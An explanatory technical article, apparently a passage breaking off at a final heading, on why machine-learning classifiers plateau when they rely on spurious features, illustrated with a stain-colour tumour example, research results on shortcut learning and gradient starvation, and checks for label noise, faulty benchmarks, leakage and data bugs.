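# Diagnosing stalled machine-learning models by finding spurious features inside them

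## What a performance plateau and a spurious feature are

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "healthy" to a picture of tissue. Engineers supply labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that those answers match the labels more often. Performance tends to climb quickly and then level off. A plateau is a stretch in which a chosen measure of performance stops improving despite more training, more data of the same kind or a larger model. Mislabelled examples or too small a model can cause a plateau. Another possible cause is that the model relies on a spurious feature, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

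Suppose a laboratory trains a model to detect tumours, using 1,000 microscope slides from two hospitals. Hospital A mostly screens healthy people and stains tissue pink. Hospital B mostly treats cancer patients and stains tissue purple. The model ignores the cells and classifies slides by colour, treating pink as healthy and purple as tumour.

| Group | Slides | Label the colour points to | Colour-only model |
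|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A | 490 | healthy | 100% right |
| Healthy, hospital B | 10 | tumour | 0% right |
| Tumour, hospital A | 10 | healthy | 0% right |
| Tumour, hospital B | 490 | tumour | 100% right |

The model is right on 980 slides out of 1,000, or 98%, and it has no ability to recognise a tumour.

This table illustrates most of the field's terms. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere the task has to be done. Here it is stain colour, since a third hospital might stain everything pink. The core feature is the property that determines the label, here the appearance of the cells. The agreement rate, λ, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature points to the correct label, here 980 out of 1,000, so λ = 0.98. A group contains all examples with the same label and the same value of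 the spurious feature. Colour points to the correct label in the two groups of 490, called majority groups, and to the wrong label in the two groups of 10, called minority groups.

Overall accuracy is the share of all examples that the model gets right, which is 98% here. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, or (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, which is 0%.

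Overall accuracy hides the failure because it weights each group by its size. If the model is right on a share M of the majority slides and a share m of the minority slides, its overall accuracy is λM + (1 − λ)m. With λ at 0.98, raising accuracy on the minority slides from 0% to 100% adds only two percentage points. A second model that judged the cells and was right 95% of the time in every group would score 95% on all three measures, but an engineer who chose by overall accuracy would pick the colour-only model instead.

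Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the laboratory wanted to know which hospital had prepared a slide, colour would be the core feature. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious under this definition. The survey distinguishes spurious correlations that hold in the world at large, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds do, from those that arise from the way people collected the data. The stain colour is the second kind, since it predicts cancer only because of which two hospitals sent slides.

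A real experiment closely resembles the invented one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) took 1,000 images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy tissue and breast-cancer metastases. One hospital's images have a pink cast and the other's are more purple. The four groups made up 49, 1, 1 and 49% of the set. They trained a network on 800 of the images, used the other 200 for validation, and tested it on 6,800 more, 1,700 from each group. They did the same with Squares, a set of artificial images in which the brightness of a small square sets the label and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.

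| Model and data | Overall accuracy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented colour-only model | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Squares, validation | 97.5% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| Squares, balanced test | 51.1% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Camelyon17, training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17, validation | 99.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Camelyon17, balanced test | 55.3% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

The Squares network's results are almost identical to the colour-only model's. On Camelyon17, the drop from 99.0% to 55.3% is nearly as bad, since random guessing would score 50% on the balanced test. The validation figures for single groups are less reliable because each minority group has only two validation images. The 75.0% and 0.0% therefore mean that the network classified both images in one minority group correctly and both in the other incorrectly.

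### Three kinds of plateau

People use "plateau" for at least three different observations, and a spurious feature is not equally likely to be behind each.

One kind of performance plateau is a training loss that stops falling. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, and ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the weights to minimise its average over all training examples. A model that could use only colour would reach a limit. If it gives probability p to the label that the colour points to, its average logarithmic loss is −λ ln p − (1 − λ) ln(1 − p), where λ is the fraction of training slides on which the colour points to the correct label. This loss is smallest at p = λ. For λ = 0.98 the minimum is about 0.098, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives each label probability 0.5, and further training on those slides would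 not lower it.

A spurious feature alone seldom stalls the training of a large network, because the network can memorise the exceptions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an early demonstration. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Ordinary training brought the loss close to zero and the training accuracy to 100% in every group. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, the network could no longer fit every image, and training accuracy was 97.6% overall and 35.7% in the worst group. The spurious background largely determined which birds the network still misclassified. So a spurious feature can contribute to a stalled training loss, but only where something else (a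 penalty, a small model, a short training run) keeps the network from memorising the minority examples.

The second observation is that held-out accuracy stops rising. Held-out examples come from the same collection as the training data, but the network does not train on them, so memorised exceptions do not help it there. A network that relies on the spurious feature and has memorised the exceptions will therefore level off at about the agreement rate, as the Squares network did at 97.5% on its validation images. A spurious feature can cause this plateau by itself, but the accuracy at the plateau does not identify the cause, since a network trained on a collection with 2% of its labels wrong could level off at the same accuracy.

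A model can also score well on the usual test set while its score on data from new sources or in minority groups does not rise. This plateau is the most typical of a spurious feature, and it can occur while both other measures look excellent. After ordinary training, the Waterbirds network scored 97.3% on average at test time and 60.0% in the worst group. The same procedure gave 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender.

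The usual test set cannot reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy task. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly: use shape, use position, or count white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three also work on any test set with the same arrangement, so a high score there doesn't show which rule the network learned. When they moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had been using position.

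The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and knowing the hospital's pneumonia rate was then enough to guess the diagnosis fairly well. Collecting more scans from the same hospitals would not have removed the link between hospital and pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues note that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets. In the tumour example, 100,000 slides in the same proportions would leave the agreement rate at 0.98.

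### The names of the problem

Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning, and define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Research on group robustness, following Sagawa and colleagues, groups the data by label and spurious feature and tries to raise accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Other researchers write about confounders, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. Delzer and Bender complain that each community mostly cites its own members, so a search for any one term will miss much of the research. The terms also differ somewhat in meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data that becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

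Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to read and calculate. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with number cards and reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present did. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner despite them, and in 6% of those in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number.

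The effect still appears in benchmark datasets. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined five collections of clinical speech recordings. They trained classifiers either on the full recordings or only on the stretches without speech, and compared them by F1-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With one widely used set of speech features, classifiers for dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control that affects speech, scored 0.90 when trained on silence and 0.87 when trained on full recordings. For depression, both scored 0.74. In the two Parkinson's collections, full recordings gave higher scores than silence, 0.74 against 0.46 in one and 0.75 against 0.65 in the other. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, so a gap of 0.03 means little, but if the classifiers were detecting the disorder, those trained on silence should score far below those trained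 on full recordings.

Such a result shows that the recordings contain a spurious feature, but not whether a model trained on the full recordings relies on it, because that model can also use the speech.

### Looking inside the model

One way to find out whether a model relies on a feature is to change the conditions, as Pfungst did, and see whether accuracy falls. For the tumour classifier, that means testing it on slides whose colour and cells indicate different diagnoses. The laboratory has 20 such slides, so if it holds out a fifth of its collection for testing, the test set will contain about four of them. Someone must also already suspect colour to think of sorting the slides this way.

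Internal analysis examines a model's activations, weights or gradients as well as its answers. A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. An activation is one of the numbers that a layer produces for a particular input. A gradient is a list of slopes that show how much the loss or the output would change if each weight, activation or input value changed slightly.

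An engineer can use these to look for a spurious feature that nobody has named yet, for example by mapping which parts of a slide contributed most to the answer. An engineer who already suspects colour can test for it with a method that Delzer and Bender describe. The method finds the direction in which a layer's activations differ between images with and without the suspected feature, then uses the gradient to measure how strongly the output responds to a small shift in that direction. A strong response is evidence that the model uses colour. Just finding colour in the activations is weaker evidence, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output.

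The shortage of exceptions still limits the method somewhat. The images compared should normally all have the same label, because otherwise the direction will mix colour with the signs of cancer. Among the healthy slides, that leaves 490 pink ones to compare with 10 purple ones.

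## Why accuracy stalls when a model relies on a spurious feature

If a model judges slides only by their colour, its accuracy is limited by how well colour predicts the label. It could exceed that limit by learning to recognise tumour cells. But a network learns from its errors, and a model at the limit makes few of them, so it learns about the cells slowly. If it first memorises the slides it still gets wrong, it may stop learning about the cells.

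### The ceiling

For any agreement rate λ above one half, the ceiling is λ, so for the tumour slides it is 98%.

The loss has a matching floor, which the model reaches when the probability p that it gives to the label colour points to equals λ. A classifier computes p from a number called the logit, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)) and is zero when the model is undecided. The best logit is therefore ln(λ/(1 − λ)). Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, prove this for any classifier that depends only on the spurious feature. For λ = 0.98 the best logit is ln 49, or about 3.89, and the average loss is

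−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098.

The second term comes from the 20 slides whose colour predicts the wrong label. They make up 2% of the collection and account for about 80% of the remaining loss.

### The slowdown

Those 20 slides give the network a reason to learn about cells, but a weak one. With this loss, each slide contributes to the gradient in proportion to its error signal, the amount by which the model's probability for the correct label falls short of 1. A model at the colour-only optimum has an error signal of 0.02 on each majority slide and 0.98 on each minority slide. The average over the collection is

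0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392,

or 2λ(1 − λ) in general. If colour and label were unrelated, colour would be no help, the model would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the average error signal would be 1/2. Dividing one by the other gives 4λ(1 − λ), the factor by which the correlation shrinks the gradient for the core feature.

| Agreement rate λ | Accuracy ceiling | Best logit | Loss floor | Error signal left, 2λ(1 − λ) | Ratio, 4λ(1 − λ) |
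|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.180 | 0.36 |
| 0.98 | 98% | 3.89 | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

At λ = 0.98, the gradient that trains the network to use the cells is about a thirteenth of what it would be in a balanced collection. Half of it comes from the 980 majority slides and half from the 20 minority slides. Both groups push the network towards using the cells, because the cells match the label on every slide. Their gradients for colour point in opposite directions and cancel, so the network's reliance on colour doesn't change.

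Qiu and colleagues derive this ratio for a network that splits into two parts, one at the colour-only optimum and the other with an output close to zero. The ratio compares gradients at that moment, so it does not mean that training takes exactly thirteen times as long. In their calculations, the slowdown eases as the network becomes more confident about the core feature.

Accuracy can stay flat while the loss falls. Suppose the part of the network that uses cells adds a logit g in favour of the correct label, and the part that uses colour adds a logit s in favour of the label colour points to. The total for the correct label is g + s on majority slides and g − s on minority slides, so the network gets the minority slides right only once g exceeds s. At first g is 0 and s is 3.89. If s always takes the value that minimises the loss for the current g, s falls as g rises, and they meet at about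 2.29. By then the loss has dropped from 0.098 to 0.024, but accuracy is still 98%. In a real network g would vary from slide to slide, so accuracy would rise gradually instead of jumping, but an engineer who watched only accuracy would still see a plateau while the network was learning to use cells.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a simple mathematical model of grokking, the phenomenon where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. When the signal and the penalty on large weights are both small, the nuisance weights, which do not carry the core feature, change quickly. The weight on the core feature then follows a roughly logistic curve that starts nearly flat.

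### Why the network learns colour first

The slowdown occurs only if the network learns the spurious feature before the core feature. The usual explanation for learning it first is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple patterns before complex ones. Researchers disagree about what makes a pattern simple.

Qiu and colleagues call a feature simple if gradient descent can learn it with little computation. They study parities, which are products of k inputs, each +1 or −1. In a network with n inputs, adding two more inputs to the parity shrinks its gradient at the start of training by a factor of roughly n. The spurious feature's gradient is also multiplied by 2λ − 1 relative to the core feature's, because the spurious feature predicts the label correctly on only a fraction λ of examples. At λ = 0.98 that factor is 0.96, a reduction far too small to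 offset a real difference in complexity.

Other researchers emphasise feature strength, meaning how large a feature is in the data. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse a small convolutional network whose inputs consist of patches. One patch carries the core feature with strength β_c, another carries the spurious feature with strength β_s, and the rest are noise. The network's weight on each feature grows in proportion to the square of its current value, so a small early lead soon becomes a large one. The spurious feature wins if

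β_c³ < β_s³(2λ − 1).

At λ = 0.98, this holds whenever the core feature is less than about 98.6% as strong as the spurious one. At λ = 0.6, it holds only when the core feature is less than about 58% as strong. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first even when the groups are imbalanced, so a high agreement rate alone does not produce a shortcut.

Deng and colleagues show that when the network relies on the spurious feature instead of the core one, test accuracy equals the agreement rate and worst-group accuracy is zero, as for the colour-only tumour model. Their theorem covers only early training, so it does not rule out the network learning the core feature later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves the same order of learning under a different simplification, which treats the network's output as a linear function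 of its weights.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias concerns which feature a network learns first, and gradient starvation is an explanation of why it may then fail to learn the others. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) points out that once a network confidently classifies an example using one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The network then has little chance to learn a second feature from that example, even if the second feature predicts the label well.

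They illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, they shift the points slightly so that a straight line just separates the classes. The network now reaches almost zero loss using the horizontal coordinate alone, so its boundary runs very close to the points. It still did not learn the curved boundary when they trained it for longer, penalised large weights, or switched to another common optimiser.

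Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if increasing the first feature's strength reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. Strength measures how much a direction in the network's weights affects its outputs across the training examples. They prove that starvation occurs when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the examples. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights.

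In both gradient starvation and the slowdown derivation, correct answers shrink the error signal. In the derivation, the exceptions preserve some of that signal, so the network still learns the core feature, but late. Gradient starvation doesn't require exceptions and can leave a feature permanently underused. The two accounts agree in the extreme case. If λ were 1, the ratio 4λ(1 − λ) would be zero, and the slides would provide no signal for learning to use the cells once the network was fully confident in colour.

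The accounts also lead to different remedies. The derivation suggests lowering λ, while Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalizing large logits so that the network never becomes confident enough for the error signal to vanish. They add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, because ignoring weaker features then protects the network from overfitting.

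### Experiments with Boolean functions

These ideas are hard to test on photographs and slides because researchers can't control how complex a background or a stain is. Qiu and colleagues therefore built artificial data from strings of +1s and −1s. A core function computes the label from one set of positions. A simpler spurious function uses a separate set, and its output matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining positions, if any, are noise.

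The researchers used two families of functions. In a parity, changing any one input flips the answer, and knowing only some of the inputs doesn't help predict it. A staircase function adds up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and takes the sign of the total. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, which makes it much easier to learn than a parity of the same length. The researchers argue that this also makes it closer to real data.

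In the main experiments, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units trained on fresh examples at every step. The researchers recorded how long the network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core function on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

Training time barely changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold exists because the spurious feature's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only when λ is high enough, and because what the network has learned about the spurious feature is harder for gradient descent to undo at high λ. The slowdown ratio has no threshold, but it would contribute to the same pattern because it is still 0.64 at λ = 0.8, then drops to 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99.

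Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, and even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. With unlimited data, however, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. The ceiling is therefore temporary for a network that keeps receiving new examples.

#### Separate subnetworks

The weights showed that the network learned the two features in mostly separate neurons. Almost all the neurons that responded to the spurious positions early in training kept responding to them. The neurons that later learned the core function had not responded to those positions at the start.

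Nobody can read a neuron's role in an image network directly from its weights, so the researchers retrained only the last layer, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious feature, and checked which neurons received large weights. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons mattered for the bird and 72 for the background, with only 6 in common. On CelebA the counts were 149 and 134, with 12 in common. Removing the 6 shared neurons from the Waterbirds network lowered its score for recognising birds only from 0.83 to 0.78. This separation helps explain why retraining the last layer on balanced data can reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature.

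Qiu and colleagues assumed the separation in their theory and wrote that proving it would be difficult. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves it for XOR, the parity of two inputs. The proof covers all of a two-layer network's training, without linearising the network or training one layer at a time. The network splits into disjoint parts for the core and spurious features, and retains the spurious one.

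#### Retention of the spurious feature

In the Boolean experiments too, the network retained the spurious feature after learning the core function. At high λ, the researchers could still decode the feature easily after long training, even when they penalised large weights. At λ of about 0.6, the feature gradually faded.

As the logit g grows, the value of the logit s that minimises the loss falls, but not to zero. Qiu and colleagues write that it vanishes when g becomes infinite, but minimising their formula gives half the original logit, or about 1.95 for λ = 0.98. This still supports their broader conclusion that a network that has learned to recognise tumour cells would have a reason to keep giving weight to colour. Such a network could still fail on a minority slide whose cells were hard to read.

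Whether neurons remain spurious may depend on how the network is trained. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) examines networks trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. At a learning rate of 0.1, neurons that responded mainly to colour early in training did not keep doing so. Large updates repeatedly reset their growing reliance on colour, presumably when the network misclassified digits whose colour did not fit the pattern. The Boolean experiments used a default learning rate of 0.0001, a thousand times smaller. The networks and data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it counts against assuming that spurious neurons always persist.

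Qiu and colleagues found that image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were much less sensitive to the agreement rate than networks that started from random weights. On Waterbirds, the networks that started from random weights failed to learn the birds at all. A pretrained network already contains features that help it recognise objects, so the slowdown derivation describes it less well.

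The network also learned features in a less clear order than the derivation suggests. With staircase functions, it learned parts of the core and spurious features at the same time, which undermines repair methods that use a model's early errors to identify minority examples.

### Memorised exceptions and larger datasets

The networks in the main Boolean experiments trained on new examples at every step, so memorising one would not have helped with the next. The tumour laboratory trains its network repeatedly on the same 1,000 slides, so the network can reduce its loss on each of the 20 minority slides by learning a detail that identifies that slide, such as a fold in the tissue.

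Once the network has memorised all 20 minority slides, they stop producing errors, which removes half of the signal that was driving it to learn about cells. The other half, from the majority slides, also shrinks. Only the minority slides had kept the network from becoming more confident in colour, and as its confidence grows, the majority slides stop producing errors too. Training accuracy is now 100%. But a new purple slide of healthy tissue has different folds, so the network still calls it a tumour, and held-out accuracy stays at about 98%. Delzer and Bender's network showed a similar pattern on Camelyon17.

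Qiu and colleagues repeated their parity experiments on fixed sets of examples. With 20,000 examples, in many runs the final network correlated only weakly with the core function, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, high agreement rates still substantially reduced final performance. Limited data thus turned a delay that the network would eventually overcome with fresh data into a lasting failure.

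Suppose the laboratory now collects ten times as many slides in the same proportions, giving 9,800 majority slides and 200 minority slides. The agreement rate stays the same, and so do the ceiling, the loss floor and the slowdown ratio, but there are now 200 exceptions instead of 20. Memorising them takes more of the network's capacity, and they are more varied, so using the appearance of the cells becomes a more efficient way to fit them. A test set made from a fifth of the slides would also contain about 40 exceptions instead of 4, which makes the failure easier to measure.

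More data of the same kind can therefore end the plateau without changing the ceiling, but even ten times as much may not be enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* shows that a network trained on just enough samples to learn XOR by itself still relies on the shortcut when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

The mix of slides matters more than the total. If the laboratory added 180 minority slides to its original 1,000, instead of 9,000 new slides, it would still have the same 200 exceptions as in the larger collection. The agreement rate would fall to 0.83, and the slowdown ratio would rise to 0.56, about seven times its original value.

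### Plateaus at a partial solution

A network can also stall on a simple solution that is incomplete but not spurious. This happens in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens, and its attention layers determine how much information each position takes from the others.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks with fresh data at every step. In their main task, the input is a list of 16 numbers. The network must copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss levels off for a while and then drops suddenly.

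During the plateau, the network already copies the first number correctly but mostly repeats a single token for the rest. After around 50 training steps, about 80% of its outputs match the next output, and its internal representations at different positions become almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moves, but the attention layer still improves, directing a noticeably larger share of its attention to the relevant numbers.

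Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was the bottleneck by manipulating it. Multiplying the attention on the relevant numbers by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged it. When they gave a new network the attention weights and input representations from a fully trained one, the plateau largely disappeared. Supplying the trained weights of the other main layer instead made little difference. These results are strong evidence that slow learning of attention causes this plateau, at least in small transformers on artificial tasks.

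The evidence from language models is narrower. In the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between representations rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. Larger models therefore have the same internal symptom early in training, but these measurements do not show that slow attention learning causes their later plateaus.

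#### When a partial solution gets in the way

Copying the first number is part of the full solution, so the network can keep doing it. Other partial solutions have to be replaced. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Every sequence came from a different chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence.

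The model first assigned every token equal probability. It then learned to count how often each token had appeared, and its loss levelled off at almost exactly the value this strategy gives. After a long plateau, it switched abruptly to the correct strategy, counting how often each token had followed the current one. Single-layer networks never made the switch.

To find out whether the simpler strategy helped, Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that overall token counts carried no information. The network then learned the correct strategy much faster, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain, so counting tokens had apparently slowed learning. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that this happens because the two layers have to work together. Until the second layer begins to learn its role, the gradient pushes the first towards attending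 to the current token instead of the previous one.

Simple partial solutions can speed up learning instead of delaying it. Edelman and colleagues contrast their result with theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues in which this happens. With staircase functions, for example, a network that has learned x₁ is closer to learning x₁x₂.

A partial solution is a stepping stone if the full solution builds on it, and a distraction if the network has to replace it, as with token counting. It is spurious if it works only because of the mix of examples in the training data. Token counting can also be spurious. It is informative on the original chains but useless on chains where every token is equally common, so a network that had to handle both could not rely on it.

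The pattern of errors helps distinguish these cases. In the number task, the network gets the first output right but fails on later ones in every kind of sequence. A colour-only tumour model gets almost every ordinary slide right, and its errors fall on the slides where colour and cells indicate different diagnoses. Further training is also more likely to help with the number task, because the network receives new sequences at every step and cannot reduce its loss by memorising them, whereas the tumour model can memorise its 20 exceptions.

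## Ruling out the other causes of a plateau

Accuracy alone is not enough to tell what caused a plateau. Most of the ordinary causes take less work to test for than a spurious feature, so it makes sense to start with them. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

### Faulty test items

If a test marks correct answers as wrong, a better model may not get a better score. To check for this, the engineer collects the items the model repeatedly fails and asks experts whether a correct answer would pass.

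OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For each problem, a model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so valid fixes without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the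 description.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% had little left to gain. A model can exceed this limit by guessing the required name or remembering it from training. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed. Reviewing a random sample of the problems o3 passed would show whether faults are more common among the failures.

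On its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, the research organisation Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Switching to another benchmark may not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the tumour model judges cells perfectly, but 2% of the labels in the held-out set are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is 98%, the same as that of a colour-only model on correctly labelled slides in the laboratory's usual proportions. On 10,000 held-out slides, each model would be marked wrong 200 times.

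| Group, by true diagnosis | Slides | Cell-judging model, 2% of labels wrong | Colour-only model, labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A | 4,900 | 98 errors | 0 errors |
| Healthy, hospital B | 100 | 2 errors | 100 errors |
| Tumour, hospital A | 100 | 2 errors | 100 errors |
| Tumour, hospital B | 4,900 | 98 errors | 0 errors |
| Overall accuracy | | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy with four equal groups | | 98% | 50% |

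Balanced data separates the two causes, because the label errors affect 2% of every group, while the colour-only model's errors all fall in two groups. The training loss can't separate them, because a network trained with 2% random label errors that it doesn't memorise has the same loss floor as the colour-only model, 0.098.

In practice the engineer has only the recorded labels, and sorting by those is misleading. Of the purple tumour slides, 98 are labelled "healthy", so they are grouped with the 98 slides from hospital B that really are healthy. The cell-judging model then appears to fail on half of that group. Across the four recorded groups it appears to make 2, 98, 98 and 2 errors, which looks very much like reliance on colour. Even on a test set with equal numbers from each recorded group, this perfect model would score only about 75%.

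Having a pathologist re-read some of the missed slides, without seeing the recorded label or the model's answer, can show whether the labels are wrong or the model relies on colour. The pathologist will nearly always agree with the model if the labels are wrong, but will agree with the label if the model relies on colour. Someone also needs to check the labels in a balanced test set.

Real labelling mistakes may not be random. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) treats errors that depend on the individual input as more realistic, and produces them by degrading images, for instance by filling in the gaps of a handwritten digit until it resembles an 8. If pathologists more often misread healthy tissue stained purple, the wrong labels will cluster in a minority group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and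 Label Noise* (2026) tests repair methods with up to 60% of labels wrong in minority groups and none wrong elsewhere. The paper also notes that Waterbirds itself contains mislabelled images, so finding wrong labels does not rule out a spurious feature.

### A bug in the data processing

A processing bug can corrupt part of the data without stopping the program. Christoph Molnar describes an example in *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model*. His model forecast how much water would flow past 26 sites in the western United States between April and July. It issued forecasts on several dates from January to July, and the later ones should have been more accurate because more information was available.

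After Molnar added new weather features, performance dropped slightly. That alone did not worry him, since he had not yet tuned the model for them. But when he broke the loss down by date, it rose steeply on the last date at most sites. He then measured permutation importance, which is how much the error grows when one feature's values are shuffled between examples. When he shuffled values only within the last date, every weather feature had an importance of zero.

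Molnar had accidentally introduced missing values into the weather features for that date. His training software, LightGBM, accepts missing values, so it raised no error. He concedes that he could have found the bug without interpretability, but only by counting missing values separately for each date.

That count is the test that takes less work, if someone thinks of it. For the tumour model, the engineer would open a few slides from each hospital as they reach the network, after cropping and resizing, and look for blank, duplicated or wrongly coloured images. A bug is the likely cause if one source or file type has abnormal inputs and correcting them restores accuracy.

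### Leakage

Leakage means that training uses information that will not be available when the model is in use. It usually inflates the test score instead of capping it, and the high score does not carry over to new data. A spurious feature can produce the same pattern.

In the tumour example, leakage could occur if several slides came from one patient and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. The network could then recognise the patient's tissue instead of diagnosing it. To test for this, the engineer keeps each patient's slides together in one set and retrains. If accuracy falls, the earlier score depended on leakage. A colour-only model would still score about 98%, because the new split wouldn't change how well colour predicts the label.

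Leakage can also hide faulty test items. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. A rising score on this benchmark could therefore reflect greater exposure to the answers.

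### Optimisation trouble and model size

If the training loss itself has stalled, the optimiser may be the cause. A quick test is to train the network on only 20 slides with no penalty on large weights. A working network should memorise them. If its loss stays near 0.693, no better than guessing, something is wrong with the training setup.

If the network passes, the engineer can try other learning rates and starting weights, and train for longer. Optimisation is the likely cause if one of these changes lowers the loss and raises held-out accuracy in every group. But even if longer training ends the plateau, a spurious feature could still be the cause, because a strong spurious correlation also slows learning of the core feature.

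To test whether the model is too small, the engineer trains a larger one on the same slides. If size was the limit, accuracy should rise on both training and held-out slides, again in every group. If only training accuracy rises, the larger network has probably just memorised more exceptions. Low training accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is too small. The heavily penalised Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained could not fit all its images, but its errors were concentrated in the worst group.

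### Information missing from the input

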